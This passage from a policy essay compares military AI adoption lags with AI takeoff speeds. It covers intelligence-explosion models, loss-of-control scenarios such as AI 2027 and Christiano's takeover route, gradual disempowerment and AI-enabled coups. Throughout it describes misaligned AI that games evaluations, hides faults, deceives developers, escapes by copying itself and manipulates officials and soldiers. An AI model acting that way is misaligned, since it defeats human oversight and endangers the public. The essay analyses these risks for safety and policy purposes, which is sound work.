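Small autonomous drones should be faster to field than warships, but they face the problems with mass production, oversight and onboard computing that Steckler described for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. These obstacles largely explain why improvements in laboratory models can reach an analyst's screen in months but take much longer to reach a drone. Removing one obstacle may not help much while the others remain. For example, a drone maker that can shrink a new model to fit a drone's computer in a week still has to wait if the tests for lethal use take a year.

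Hegseth's strategy includes projects meant to shorten these times. One of them, Open Arsenal, aims to turn intelligence about enemy technology into new weapons "in hours not years". He wanted a first demonstration from each project within six months. A demonstration involves a few prototypes and a willing unit, but fielding also takes supplies, training, maintenance and commanders who trust the system.

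The military is also still creating the organisations that would use such weapons. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that two months after Hegseth proposed the command, officials were setting deadlines for the work needed to establish it. Some units can use autonomous weapons before the command exists, but building the armed forces around these weapons would take much longer.

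### The comparison with electricity

*Engines of Power* (2023), by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, examines how electricity, an earlier general-purpose technology, affected armed forces. They argue that general-purpose technologies affect military power broadly but only after a long delay, and that much of the effect comes indirectly, through civilian industry. Countries gain most when their armed forces can draw on a strong civilian industry in the new technology. Ding and Dafoe think AI could plausibly transform armed forces in a similar way.

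If they are right, early purchases are a poor measure of integration. The official who could not connect GenAI.mil to an inbox was like a factory owner who had bought an electric motor but had not yet rearranged the work around it. Hegseth seems to agree with this part of the argument, since he tells the department in his memorandum to redesign its work around AI instead of adding AI to existing routines.

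The comparison with electrification probably exaggerates the delay for software. Electrification required power stations, wiring and new machines, whereas a military can run a new AI model on computers and networks it already has. Electricity also did not improve every few months, as AI models do. Its history is therefore more useful for estimating how long armed forces take to reorganise around AI than how long they take to install the next model.

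Takeoff speed affects these two delays differently. In a gradual takeoff, a military could spend years reorganising while replacing its AI models. In a fast one, it might install a much better model but have no time to change anything else.

### Slow buyer or early adopter?

Many critics think the Pentagon is simply slow. The Council on Foreign Relations article mentioned earlier attributes some of the delay to misplaced worries about military AI, and Hegseth blames bureaucracy in his memorandum. The late arrival of ChatGPT and Grok supports the critics' view, as does the gap between what officials could do at home and at work.

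The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another think tank, argues that government is sometimes an early adopter. For example, the US military was using Claude in live operations by the start of 2026. Pentagon leaders were surprised by how much they depended on it, which suggests that adoption had been fast.

The early-adopter view is most convincing for software that runs on an existing platform and has a powerful sponsor, and much less convincing for weapons or for approving a second supplier before anyone urgently needs one. A military that adopts one generation of models early also won't necessarily adopt the next one early. The Pentagon adopted Claude so thoroughly that it then spent seven months replacing the model, and its engineers could have spent some of that time fielding newer ones.

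Other militaries' lags are less well documented. China's armed forces publish little about which models they use or when they received them, so outsiders can't easily calculate the lag. A country at war might field models faster than the United States, and a country without a leading AI company may have to wait for a foreign supplier.

The periods below start from different events, and none starts when a developer first had a working model. Any time the developer kept a new model in-house would add to these periods.

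| Depth of integration | Observed lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Office access (US target) | 30 days from public release | Department of War |
| Office access and unclassified staff work (ChatGPT) | At least 10 weeks from availability on Amazon's cloud; 6 to 7 months from the start of work | Nextgov, DefenseScoop, Tucker |
| Office access and unclassified staff work (Grok) | At least 8 months from the agreement to add it | Tucker |
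| Classified analysis and decision support (replacing Claude everywhere) | About 7 months from the president's order | Fortune, Prensa Libre |
| Operational decision support (replacing Claude in Maven) | Probably less than 5 months from the same order | Vincent |
| Weapons (major programmes, including hardware) | Almost 12 years from programme start to first capability | GAO |

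## How could control be lost inside a company under a fast takeoff?

Armed forces adopt new AI months late in office tools and years late in weapons, so they would be furthest behind if progress inside AI companies sped up sharply just before the first dangerous system appeared. The main reason to expect such a speed-up is that AI could take over the research that improves AI. If better software then compressed years of progress into months without new chips, the result would be a software-driven intelligence explosion.

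### The feedback loop

AI companies already hand much of their research to their own models. AI completed 1% of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026 and 26% in August, according to figures cited by Chan and colleagues. As that share grows, a company's progress depends more on how many copies of a model it can run and less on how many people it can hire.

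It could run a lot of them. Chan and colleagues estimate the number for OpenAI by dividing the amount of text its computers can generate in a day by the amount a model generates while doing one day of a researcher's work. They count text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words:

10 trillion tokens per day / 500,000 tokens per researcher-day = 20 million researchers

They think the true figure could be ten times higher or lower, but leading AI companies employ only thousands of researchers. The estimate assumes models that match human experts and cost about as much to run as today's. It also counts all the computing power OpenAI has for running models, so a company would have to stop serving customers to get the whole workforce. A company that wanted even half of it might sell less access to its best model, and armed forces could wait longer to get it.

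These automated researchers improve the software, which in effect enlarges the workforce again by letting more copies run on the same chips or making each copy better at research. The company can use an improved model almost immediately, whereas better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction. Chan and colleagues estimate that even today's pace of efficiency improvements would expand a fully automated workforce a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

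### When progress accelerates

More researchers do not guarantee faster progress, because the remaining problems also get harder. Chan and colleagues describe this contest with an equation from the economics of innovation. *A* is the quality of the software and *E* is the amount of research labour:

dA/dt = A^(1 − β) × E^λ

The left side is how fast the software improves. λ (lambda) measures how much extra progress comes from extra researchers, and β (beta) measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the software gets better. Once AI does all the research, Chan and colleagues assume that software twice as good supplies twice as much labour, so *E* is proportional to *A*. Substituting that into the equation and dividing by *A* gives

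growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β)

where *c* is a constant. The growth rate rises as the software improves if λ is larger than β, and falls if λ is smaller. Researchers usually express this as a ratio, r = λ / β, which they call the returns to research effort. If *r* is below 1, ideas get harder to find faster than the workforce grows, and progress fades. At exactly 1 the two effects cancel out and the software keeps improving at a constant rate. If *r* is above 1, the growing workforce more than makes up for the harder problems, and progress accelerates.

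Chan and colleagues take their values from a study by Ho and Whitfill, whose central estimates of *r* for three subfields of AI research run from 1.2 to 1.9. The averages across the three are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, a difference of 0.39. Each doubling of software quality therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. At today's pace a doubling takes about 4.5 months, so the next two would take 3.4 and 2.6 months. After about 8.5 doublings, or roughly 17 months, progress would be ten times faster, and what takes a year at today's pace would take about five weeks.

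By these numbers, a fixed delay leaves a military further behind as progress speeds up. Suppose it gets each model three months after the model first works, which is about the shortest plausible lag for ChatGPT on GenAI.mil. The company's software gets about 1.6 times better in the first three of the 17 months and about 11 times better in the last three.

The average λ of 1.40 looks odd because it implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times faster, although researchers who work at the same time normally duplicate some of each other's work. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes a standard version of the model in which λ can't exceed 1 for this reason. If λ is 1 and *r* stays the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17. But if λ is 1 and β stays at 1.01, *r* drops to 0.99 and progress doesn't accelerate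 at all. The 17-month figure is therefore best read as an illustration of what *r* above 1 could mean.

### What could slow the loop

The estimates of *r* are uncertain even without that problem. Ho and Whitfill's 90% intervals for the three subfields are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so two of the three include values at which progress would fade. They measured research labour by counting people who had published in a field, which can miss contributions from neighbouring fields.

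The historical data also come from years when companies were buying many more chips. Some of the progress that the estimates credit to researchers may have come from the chips, in which case *r* would be lower during an explosion that relied on software alone. But most estimates leave out improvements that companies make after a model's main training, which could mean *r* is higher. Economists have checked these equations mostly against growth of a few per cent a year, so applying them to millions of AI researchers is a big extrapolation. The evidence on diminishing returns weakly favours acceleration.

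A shortage of computing power may be a more serious obstacle, because it could stop the loop even if *r* is well above 1. AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, and millions of them would have too few if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. In that case, the limited data available suggest that software alone can't produce an explosion. More efficient software wouldn't solve this by itself, since it reduces the computing power needed for experiments and training runs in the same proportion.

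The loop could continue if small experiments reliably predict what will work at full scale. Researchers already extrapolate from very small models, but some methods that help large models do little for small ones. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed and say only more data can settle the question. The companies hold much of that data.

Training data could also run short. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. People may also struggle to write useful examples for a system that outperforms them. Companies have partly avoided this in mathematics and programming by letting models attempt problems and learn from whether they succeed.

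This works best where a computer can check the answer quickly. An AI agent can change some code, run it and measure the result, but a biologist may wait weeks for an experiment. A data shortage might therefore slow AI's progress in biology more than its progress in AI research. Paul Christiano, the safety researcher who proposed the economic test of takeoff speed, doesn't find this very reassuring. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he and Patel discussed why a system that learned everything inside a data centre could still be too capable for people to control.

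Some research tasks may be hard to automate. If people still do a tenth of the work at their old speed, and nothing else can go ahead without it, research can become at most ten times faster, however fast the AI is. If AI takes over half of the remaining human work, the limit rises to twenty times. In a theoretical model by Davidson and colleagues, fast enough automation of both software and hardware research produces an explosion despite such bottlenecks. But nobody yet has good data on which tasks will resist automation or how much they will hold up the rest.

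Finally, training takes time. The longest runs for leading models now last three months or more, and an AI researcher can't shorten one simply by thinking faster. Training time could therefore set a minimum gap between generations of models. If a new model never took less than three months to train, a military with a two-month lag could field every model before the next one appeared.

Companies have ways around this limit. They can keep improving a model after its main training, as OpenBrain does with Agent-2 in *AI 2027*, and better training methods can reach the same ability in less time. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much these methods can achieve.

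### Explosion, speed-up or fizzle

Ord points out that AI that improves AI need not cause an intelligence explosion. Progress might become a few times faster and then stay at that rate, or the gains might quickly fade.

The pattern of the speed-up affects whether a military can keep up with new AI systems. Suppose new AI generations come six months apart before AI takes over the research. After a one-off, threefold speed-up, they come two months apart from then on. A military that takes one month to integrate each generation still keeps up, but one that takes four months is always two generations behind. In a fizzle, the gaps shrink and then lengthen again, so the military can catch up unless the dangerous system arrives while the gaps are short. In an explosion, the gaps may keep shrinking until even a military that integrates systems quickly falls behind.

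How far they can shrink depends on what Ord calls the generation time, the time it takes to go once around the loop. With *r* above 1, the equation used by Chan and colleagues has software quality reaching infinity on a particular date, about 19 months after full automation if λ and β have their average values. Researchers who use such models generally expect them to stop matching reality before then. (Ord himself uses *r* for the exponent 1 + λ − β instead of the ratio λ / β, but both equal 1 at the same point.)

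Ord shows that growth can approach infinity by a fixed date only if the generation time falls towards zero. If each trip around the loop takes some minimum time, this can't happen, however large the improvements become. Growth can still be faster than exponential. One of his examples is

dA/dt = A × log(A)

Here the growth rate keeps rising as *A* rises, but so slowly that *A* never becomes infinite. Such growth would still be extraordinarily fast.

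A minimum time between model generations would help armed forces less than it first seems, because each model could be a bigger improvement than the last. Even if new models kept arriving every three months, being one generation behind would then matter more each time. Ord adds that large jumps between models would take away society's chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do.

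He also notes that many of these models describe growth in efficiency rather than intelligence. A company that can run a hundred times as many copies of an AI has much more labour, but each copy may be no more capable of deception or escape than before. He treats the efficiency models as something of a lower bound, since the automated researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent. Still, we can't infer from *r* being above 1 when the first dangerous system will appear.

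### How people lose control of the research

Fast progress leads to a loss of control only if a system is misaligned and people fail to notice it or are unable to stop it. Chan and colleagues argue that automation makes both failures more likely, because people who no longer do the research have fewer chances to find problems and gradually lose the expertise to recognise them. If a company had 20 million AI researchers and 5,000 human ones, each human would have to supervise 4,000 AI researchers.

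Nobody yet knows how to make AI systems check one another reliably, which would be the obvious solution. Testing has also become less informative. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports Christiano's warning that AI systems can recognise tests and adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants. A model that behaves well in a test may therefore behave differently when doing real research.

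Replacing a misaligned model may not help either. Ord warns that one such system could corrupt every later one, so the company might retire the original within weeks and still have misaligned models.

The companies' safety plans may depend on the same models. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, summarises Christiano's view that the closest thing OpenAI and Anthropic have to a plan is hoping that more capable AI will solve the alignment problem for them. This could work if the models doing the safety research are trustworthy. If they are not, they may hide the faults that the company relies on them to find.

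A misaligned system might quietly direct the company's research without escaping, while managers believe they are in charge. This would be harder to notice than an escape. Either could happen even if the company has never sold the model to anyone. If the company has kept it for internal use, the armed forces may not know what it can do.

### The military in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* follows this sequence month by month. In January 2027, OpenBrain learns that Agent-2 might be able to survive outside the company and decides not to release it. The people who officially know its full abilities include 200 of the company's researchers and 50 government officials, ten of them from the defence department. That department has hired OpenBrain for hacking, data analysis and research, but it is still struggling to adopt Agent-2's predecessor.

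In February, OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to the National Security Council and the defence department. Officials are most interested in its hacking ability. Agent-2 is slightly worse than the best human hackers, but OpenBrain can run thousands of copies at once. China then steals the model. The White House sends military and intelligence staff to help guard the company, and the president orders cyberattacks on China's leading AI project, which do little serious damage.

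The theft gets a dangerous model to a foreign state faster than any purchase in the story. China's project doesn't need a contract or security approval, but it needs about a month to get Agent-2 running efficiently, and it uses the model for AI research first. A state can therefore have the newest generation of model long before its armed forces have integrated it.

In March, Agent-2 helps OpenBrain develop Agent-3. The company runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed. The copies make the company's algorithms improve only four times faster, because programming was just one of several bottlenecks. Overall progress is only about twice as fast, because about half of it had come from adding computing power. The story includes some of the frictions that Chan and colleagues discuss, but superintelligence still arrives by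 the end of the year.

OpenBrain's earlier models sometimes lied, but a later one is more seriously misaligned. It plots to gain power and wants the next system to share its aims. Researchers discover that it has lied about work that could expose it, and the news leaks. In one ending, the company shuts the model down and returns to systems whose reasoning people can follow. In the other, the company carries on because China is only months behind.

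Most of the military integration happens after that decision. The government, impressed by the AI's test results and worried about China, deploys the AI throughout the armed forces and among policymakers. The AI encourages this by pointing to the race with China, though most officials already want to use it. Its skill at planning and persuasion helps the rollout go smoothly. The bureaucracy that slowed integration in 2026 is no longer much of an obstacle, partly because the AI, which is misaligned, is helping to remove it.

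This part of the story requires officials to deploy a system soon after learning that it may have deceived its makers. They might do so, reckless as it seems, if they thought the evidence was inconclusive and the danger from China was certain. Pete Hegseth made a similar choice in a real memorandum when he put speed ahead of concerns about "imperfect alignment", though it is unclear what he meant by the phrase.

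### Christiano's takeover scenario

Christiano described a more direct route, AI takeover, in November 2026. *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September and warned then that rapid acceleration could lead to an irreversible loss of control. In *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he defines takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals and making the important decisions on Earth, with anyone who tried to stop them as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

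Paul Christiano's scenario starts with the same feedback loop. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as saying that his biggest short-term worry is automation rapidly increasing both the amount and the quality of AI research labour. He told Patel that companies would quite likely lose control of their systems at some point during a rapid intelligence explosion.

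Next, in the scenario Häggström summarises, a large group of rogue agents could gain effective control of the company that built them and copy itself to outside computers. Billions of copies, each more capable than a person, could then take over the internet's infrastructure and eventually overthrow the US government. Christiano thinks this could plausibly happen within a year, though he stresses that the timing is very uncertain.

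All of this could happen without the military having bought the model. The military matters mainly at the end, when the AI systems have to defeat it, divide it or keep it from acting. In lectures that Gibbs describes, Christiano suggested how they might do the last two. He said a system could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting goals against one another. If a government tried to shut the system down, it could also leave the public unsure whether AI was out of control or whether a government or technology company was abusing it. Soldiers could be similarly unsure whose orders were legitimate.

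A company that saw the danger might still find it hard to stop. Christiano told Patel that security at the leading companies is too weak, so a model they held back could leak or be stolen. A rival country might then continue the work, which would give the company less reason to pause. He thinks AI could go from fairly moderate effects to superhuman ability in a few months. That would leave little time to improve security after the danger becomes clear.

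Häggström's account briefly summarizes a longer conversation, and it describes the steps after the escape in much less detail than those before it. Agents that can copy themselves to outside computers can't necessarily run a country's infrastructure, let alone defeat its army. The early steps follow fairly directly from the feedback loop and weak oversight, but the later ones depend on how much a very capable system can achieve through computers and people alone.

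### Danger without access to weapons

A system that controlled its own developer could use the company's chips, money and staff accounts, and could decide how to train the next model. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) argues that a company with exclusive access to a vast superintelligent workforce could quickly develop weapons that threatened the US military. She worries about what the company's leaders might do, but a misaligned system that had taken over the company would have the same workforce.

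The AI system would also have the company's relationships with officials. Chan and colleagues warn that people with privileged access to the most advanced AI could use it to persuade particular decision-makers. A system acting for itself could do the same through ordinary business, such as briefings and advice, without accessing a military network.

It could still use the armed forces later. Cotra notes that a lead of a few months means much more during an intelligence explosion than it does today. Under the average values from Chan and colleagues, a company only one month behind near the end of the 17-month acceleration would have software about a third as good as the leader's. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, AI Futures Project's later variant of *AI 2027*, two rivals are just one month behind OpenBrain as 2027 begins.

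Cotra argues that if one company's AI is far enough ahead, other institutions and other AI systems may be unable to defend against it. The police and the military would then have to rely on the same company for protection. If its AI were loyal to someone other than the government, she says, this would be like relying on foreign double agents.

A military that adopts AI late can therefore be more likely to take a dangerous system. If it has only generation 0 when generation 5 appears, it has an obvious reason to skip the models in between, especially if it thinks a rival is about to do so. Its officers would then have no experience with the skipped models and would have learned to supervise only a much weaker one. The company, or the AI directing it, could offer to help with the integration.

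Military integration would come after the loss of control and could make that loss much harder to reverse. Before the military adopted the system, a government might still cut power to the company's data centres or send people in to seize them. Once the military relied on the system to plan operations and defend its networks, the government would need the system's help to shut it down.

### Physical obstacles

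The strongest reply is that taking over a company or the internet is much easier than defeating an army. Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, takes escapes and hacking seriously but doubts that they would lead to a military takeover. Steckler writes that an AI would have to want a military takeover, and people would have to be careless enough to give it the necessary power. The AI would also need some combination of control over existing weapons, an arsenal of its own, and a way to persuade militaries not to fight.

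Existing weapons are hard to seize remotely. The US military has more than 2 million troops and about 750 bases abroad. People guard and operate most of its equipment, which generally isn't connected to the internet. Steckler once commanded an Army company with roughly $400 million worth of equipment, including helicopters, drones and vehicles. He says AI agents could have disabled almost none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid. Today's drones mostly have human pilots and use narrow AI, and crews still have to switch them on or load them onto launchers.

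He thinks this will change slowly. Some Army cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and the system that controls US nuclear weapons used 8-inch floppy disks until 2019. A fast takeoff strengthens this argument. If dangerous capability arrives before the military has put advanced AI into its weapons, a rogue system could not take over those weapons on the day it escapes.

Building a new arsenal would take factories, materials and workers. Chan and colleagues note that even superhuman AI would need time to run experiments and set up supply chains for specialised materials. Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write *AI 2027*, expects superintelligence to overcome such limits quickly. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he imagined it converting car factories to make robots, much as governments converted civilian factories in wartime, and creating a robot economy within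 months.

Ege Erdil expects much slower progress. In a debate with Kokotajlo, published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he predicted that by next year AI would control robots well enough to do simple jobs such as folding laundry at about human speed. If he is right, a system that escaped in 2027 would still need people to run power stations, repair data centres and make chips. The misaligned AI in *AI 2027* also needs people at first, so it waits until it has enough robots before it kills everyone with a biological weapon.

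Persuading an army not to fight takes the least equipment, so physical obstacles offer less protection against it. Steckler counts threats and extortion as persuasion, along with control of something so dangerous that leaders are afraid to resist, such as nuclear weapons. He notes that soldiers would also have to obey an order to stand down. Some might refuse, but Christiano's point about confusion applies because they may not know that an AI is behind the order.

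Steckler argues that each obstacle might be overcome, but that having to overcome so many makes the worst outcomes improbable. This argument is convincing against a sudden overthrow by force. It is less convincing if the obstacles mainly cause delay, because a hidden system could work on several of them at once while people treated it as a useful product. Steckler expects the delay to help humanity by giving the world time to become more aware of the risks, but that depends on people noticing that they have lost control. If they don't, the military could itself install the system during those years.

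## What would militaries field under a gradual takeoff?

Paul Christiano was the best-known advocate of gradual takeoff. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces the debate to his 2018 post *Takeoff Speeds*. Christiano thought the main disagreement was about the years before superintelligence, rather than what happens once it exists. He expected somewhat weaker AI to have already changed the world, including its armed forces, by the time very powerful AI arrives.

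Christiano argued that if a company would pay some large sum to train an AI that could take over the world, somebody probably would have spent half as much six months earlier on an AI that merely transformed it, because they could make enormous profits in the meantime. He thought this slightly weaker system would bring almost as much economic growth and military power. If he's right, armed forces have good reason to buy the weaker system instead of waiting.

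AI developers are deliberately trying to make their systems useful, and the qualities that engineers aim for usually improve smoothly. A common objection is that human brains are much like chimpanzee brains, but only humans build rockets. Christiano answers that evolution was never selecting for the ability to build rockets, so it could appear suddenly as a side effect.

Christiano also expected adoption to speed up gradually. He reasoned that current AI is slow to deploy and very powerful AI will be fast, so AI in between should fall somewhere in the middle. For armed forces, this is the most important part of the argument and the least certain. He wasn't very confident overall either, and gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten.

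### An imagined decade

Suppose a new generation of AI arrives every two years. Generation 0 first works in year 0, and generation 5, the dangerous one, first works in year 10. Each generation reaches intelligence analysts after six months, military planners after a year, cyber units after 18 months and weapons after three years. These numbers are invented, though the shorter lags are similar to the lags for ChatGPT and Claude at the Pentagon.

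Generation 0 starts by summarising intercepted messages, and analysts check the summaries against the originals. By year 3 it also helps drones recognise vehicles, and a person approves every shot. Generation 1 takes an hour instead of a week to draft plans for moving troops and fuel.

Generation 2 is good at hacking, and cyber units use it to find flaws in their own networks and in a rival's. An intruder can do a lot of damage while an officer reads a request to block it, so by the middle of year 5 the AI has standing permission to act alone. Militaries put Generation 3 in weapons in year 9. The enemy now jams the radio links between drones and their operators, and a drone that loses contact is useless unless it can choose its own targets.

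When generation 5 first works, analysts, planners and cyber units all use generation 4, and the weapons run on generation 3. Military integration clearly precedes dangerous capability in this case.

Nobody in this story decides to hand the armed forces over to AI. Officials make 19 smaller decisions: they put five generations into each of the three kinds of staff and cyber work, and four into weapons. If each decision carries an independent 2% chance of a serious failure, the chance of at least one is

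1 − 0.98^19 ≈ 32%

An official who considers any one of these decisions sees only the 2%.

### Why refusing is hard

That official also has to consider the risk of falling behind. If a rival has already put generation 3 into its drones, refusing could lose a war, and a 2% risk of failure may look small in comparison. The rival's officials can reason the same way. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect this pressure to grow as AI improves, because countries that rely on people for defence could be at a significant disadvantage against those willing to give AI more power.

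Companies face competition too, but *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology* (Sullivan, 2026) argues that armed forces lack many of the things that make companies cautious. A doctor who relies on an unproven AI tool may be liable if it harms a patient. When a military project fails, taxpayers pay for it, and civilians near the battlefield may be harmed. In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, so it could afford some failures.

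Commanders also plan for the worst an enemy might be able to do. Nobody knows quite how useful AI will be in war, so the worst case is usually that the enemy's AI works very well. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy puts further pressure on commanders to use AI, because exercises that don't make meaningful use of it can have their resources reviewed.

Sullivan, who teaches law at the US Military Academy, gives two examples of what this pressure produces. AI tools helped Israel go from identifying 50 targets a year in Gaza to 100 a day, a roughly 700-fold increase. A rival could hardly match that by hiring more analysts. In Ukraine, a government-backed programme invites foreign companies to test weapons at the front, where they can avoid the usual months of waiting for permits.

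Leaders who worry about their own officers may also have a less respectable motive for automating their forces, even without a foreign rival. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI systems, if their owners can control them, don't take bribes, build up their own power bases or challenge orders on principle.

### Failures after deployment

Under a fast takeoff, the first serious loss of control would probably happen inside a company. In the imagined decade of gradual takeoff, the first serious failures would more likely involve systems that already have passwords, network access and sometimes weapons, and so wouldn't need to escape to do damage. For example, a cyber-defence system might mistake an exercise for an attack and cut off its own side's fuel supplies.

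People are supposed to catch such mistakes, but they tend to trust a system that is usually right. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* calls this automation bias and says that the tools that reduce an officer's mental workload also encourage the officer to leave judgement to the machine. Fielding new models more often can make this worse. Perry World House's *AI on the Frontline* warns that shorter deployment cycles leave less time for training, so operators rehearse fewer situations. It also reports that NATO members apply different confidence thresholds to their AI systems. Two allies could therefore look at the same data and disagree about whether an attack is under way.

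The harm may also build up without an obvious malfunction. Sullivan explains that under the laws of war, commanders weigh expected civilian deaths against military advantage one strike at a time. An AI that finds many more lawful targets can greatly increase total deaths even if every strike passes that test.

Withdrawing the AI gets harder each year. Kulveit and colleagues describe how employers and workers stop investing in human skills once they expect machines to take over, sometimes well before the machines can. A military that expects generation 3 to write its plans will train fewer planners while it is still using generation 2. A lieutenant who joins in year 0 could be a major by year 10 without ever planning an operation unaided. The Pentagon took about seven months to replace Claude with other AI models, and replacing AI with people would take much longer if they had to be trained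 first.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues think humanity could lose control permanently even if no AI ever escapes, plots or suddenly becomes much more capable. They call this gradual disempowerment. They argue that governments, economies and cultures serve people partly because people vote and spend, but also because these systems need people to work, pay taxes and fight. If these systems can rely on AI instead, people lose leverage they may never have noticed they had.

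Soldiers limit their own government in two ways. A government can't do too much harm to the population its soldiers come from, because the soldiers might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual soldiers and whole units can also refuse particular orders. Automation weakens both limits. AI surveillance could also help a government stop protests before they grow, which would weaken the threat of revolution.

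Countries that live on oil revenue show a milder form of the same effect, since a government that doesn't need its citizens' taxes has less reason to listen to them. The need for motivated mass armies historically gave states a reason to extend political rights, and a state with an automated army would lose that reason. Elections might continue, but politicians would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass and how to write them.

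This process could be well advanced before generation 5 exists. Generation 3 or 4 might be good enough to replace most soldiers and officials even if it could not escape its developer. For Kulveit and colleagues, the date when people lose their influence over the state therefore matters as well as the date when dangerous capability arrives. If people lose that influence first, they will have little say in what the state does with generation 5.

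*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as a series of less severe disruptions that weaken society until a critical event causes a catastrophe. Over several years of the imagined decade, the military could lose its planners and its habit of checking the AI, and find out only in a war how much they mattered.

The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds such scenarios implausible because people in them hardly resist and the feedback only makes things worse. He thinks people would organise, fight over AI and sometimes reverse course, perhaps before the most advanced systems arrive, because the expectation of powerful AI can itself cause upheaval. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's comparison of a new technology to an open door that people can decline to walk through.

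The possibility of resistance is a good argument against the view that disempowerment is inevitable, but it's weaker for armed forces than for the rest of society. People can only resist what they know about, and militaries keep much of their AI secret. A government can also describe resistance as help for the enemy. Soldiers might object, but each generation of AI would leave fewer of them in a position to do so.

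### Coups with automated forces

An army that can't refuse orders is also useful to anyone who wants to seize power. Tom Davidson, who built the takeoff model described earlier, examined this danger with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They worry that AI systems could be openly loyal to one leader, that a developer could give them a secret loyalty, or that a few people could have sole access to the most capable AI.

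In the AXRP interview *46 - Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson explains why a coup needs surprisingly few troops. Soldiers mostly want to avoid killing each other, so they tend to join whichever side they expect to win. Plotters therefore seize radio stations and important buildings to make it look as if they have already won. A tenth of the army can succeed even if most other soldiers dislike them, as long as those soldiers don't know how many others feel the same way.

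US soldiers are strongly loyal to the Constitution and expect the same of each other, so a president would struggle to get their help with a coup. Davidson thinks robots could change this. Under current law, it might be legal to program them simply to obey the commander-in-chief. A coup would need only a tenth of the robots to obey the plotters if the rest were designed to do nothing during a constitutional crisis.

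The Forethought report gives four ways to carry out a coup with military AI:

- A leader orders systems that obey him personally to seize power.
- A developer activates a secret loyalty.
- Someone hacks the systems.
- A small group uses AI to build a new force in secret.

The secret force is the only route that could work if the state had not already fielded military AI. A gradual takeoff therefore makes the first three routes available earlier relative to dangerous capability. It may make the secret force less likely, since a company is less likely to get far ahead of everyone else when progress is slow.

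Hacking is the route to a coup on which AI has advanced most. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* (2026) links this route to Anthropic's Mythos, a model that finds and exploits software flaws at scale. A hacker would still need a large number of fully autonomous weapons to hijack, and no military has enough of them yet. In the imagined decade, these weapons start to arrive in year 9.

A successful coup differs from a loss of control because a person still commands the AI, but that might not last. Davidson and his colleagues note that plotters could use a system without realising it was misaligned. Their coup might succeed for a while, until the system took power for itself.

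### Benefits of more time

Despite these dangers, a gradual takeoff gives people chances that a fast one doesn't. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* concludes that a gradual takeoff is more likely to go well overall, but isn't clearly safer in every respect.

A gradual takeoff lets people learn from small failures. After the 2010 "flash crash", a sudden fall in share prices in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced new curbs such as circuit breakers, which pause trading. Some faults only show up in use. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a tool for predicting sepsis. It did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned to rely partly on whether a doctor had already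 prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. A military that uses generation 1 for years has time to find mistakes like this before it depends on generation 4.

Defenders can also use each generation to prepare for the next. Google has added language models to its tools for testing open-source software, and the updated tools have found security problems that older methods missed. In the imagined decade, the developer of generation 4 has it for two years before generation 5 exists, and cyber units have it for the last six months of that period. Both could use it to repair the networks that generation 5 might attack.

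Armed forces are badly placed to take advantage of all this. Everyone can see what happened when a self-driving car crashes, but after an air strike the military may not know whether it hit the right people. Sullivan cites military research that found about half of the incidents in which US forces harmed civilians between 2007 and 2012 involved misidentification. Those were human errors, and an AI's errors would be at least as hard to spot. If officials classify the evidence, outside researchers can't learn from it either.

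Officials may also draw the wrong lesson from early failures. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned about superintelligence for decades, thinks an AI that could hide most but not all of its intentions would have a reason to behave well until it could hide them completely. The failures people saw would then come mainly from incompetence. As those failures became rarer, officials would trust the AI more, even if its aims were not improving.

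Narayanan and Kapoor think this is too pessimistic. They treat deception as an engineering problem, and point out that developers can inspect a model's internals and use other AI systems to help detect it. They may be right, but that depends on detection improving at least as fast as concealment. Gradual takeoff gives researchers longer to work on detection but doesn't guarantee that they will succeed.

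### Yudkowsky's objection

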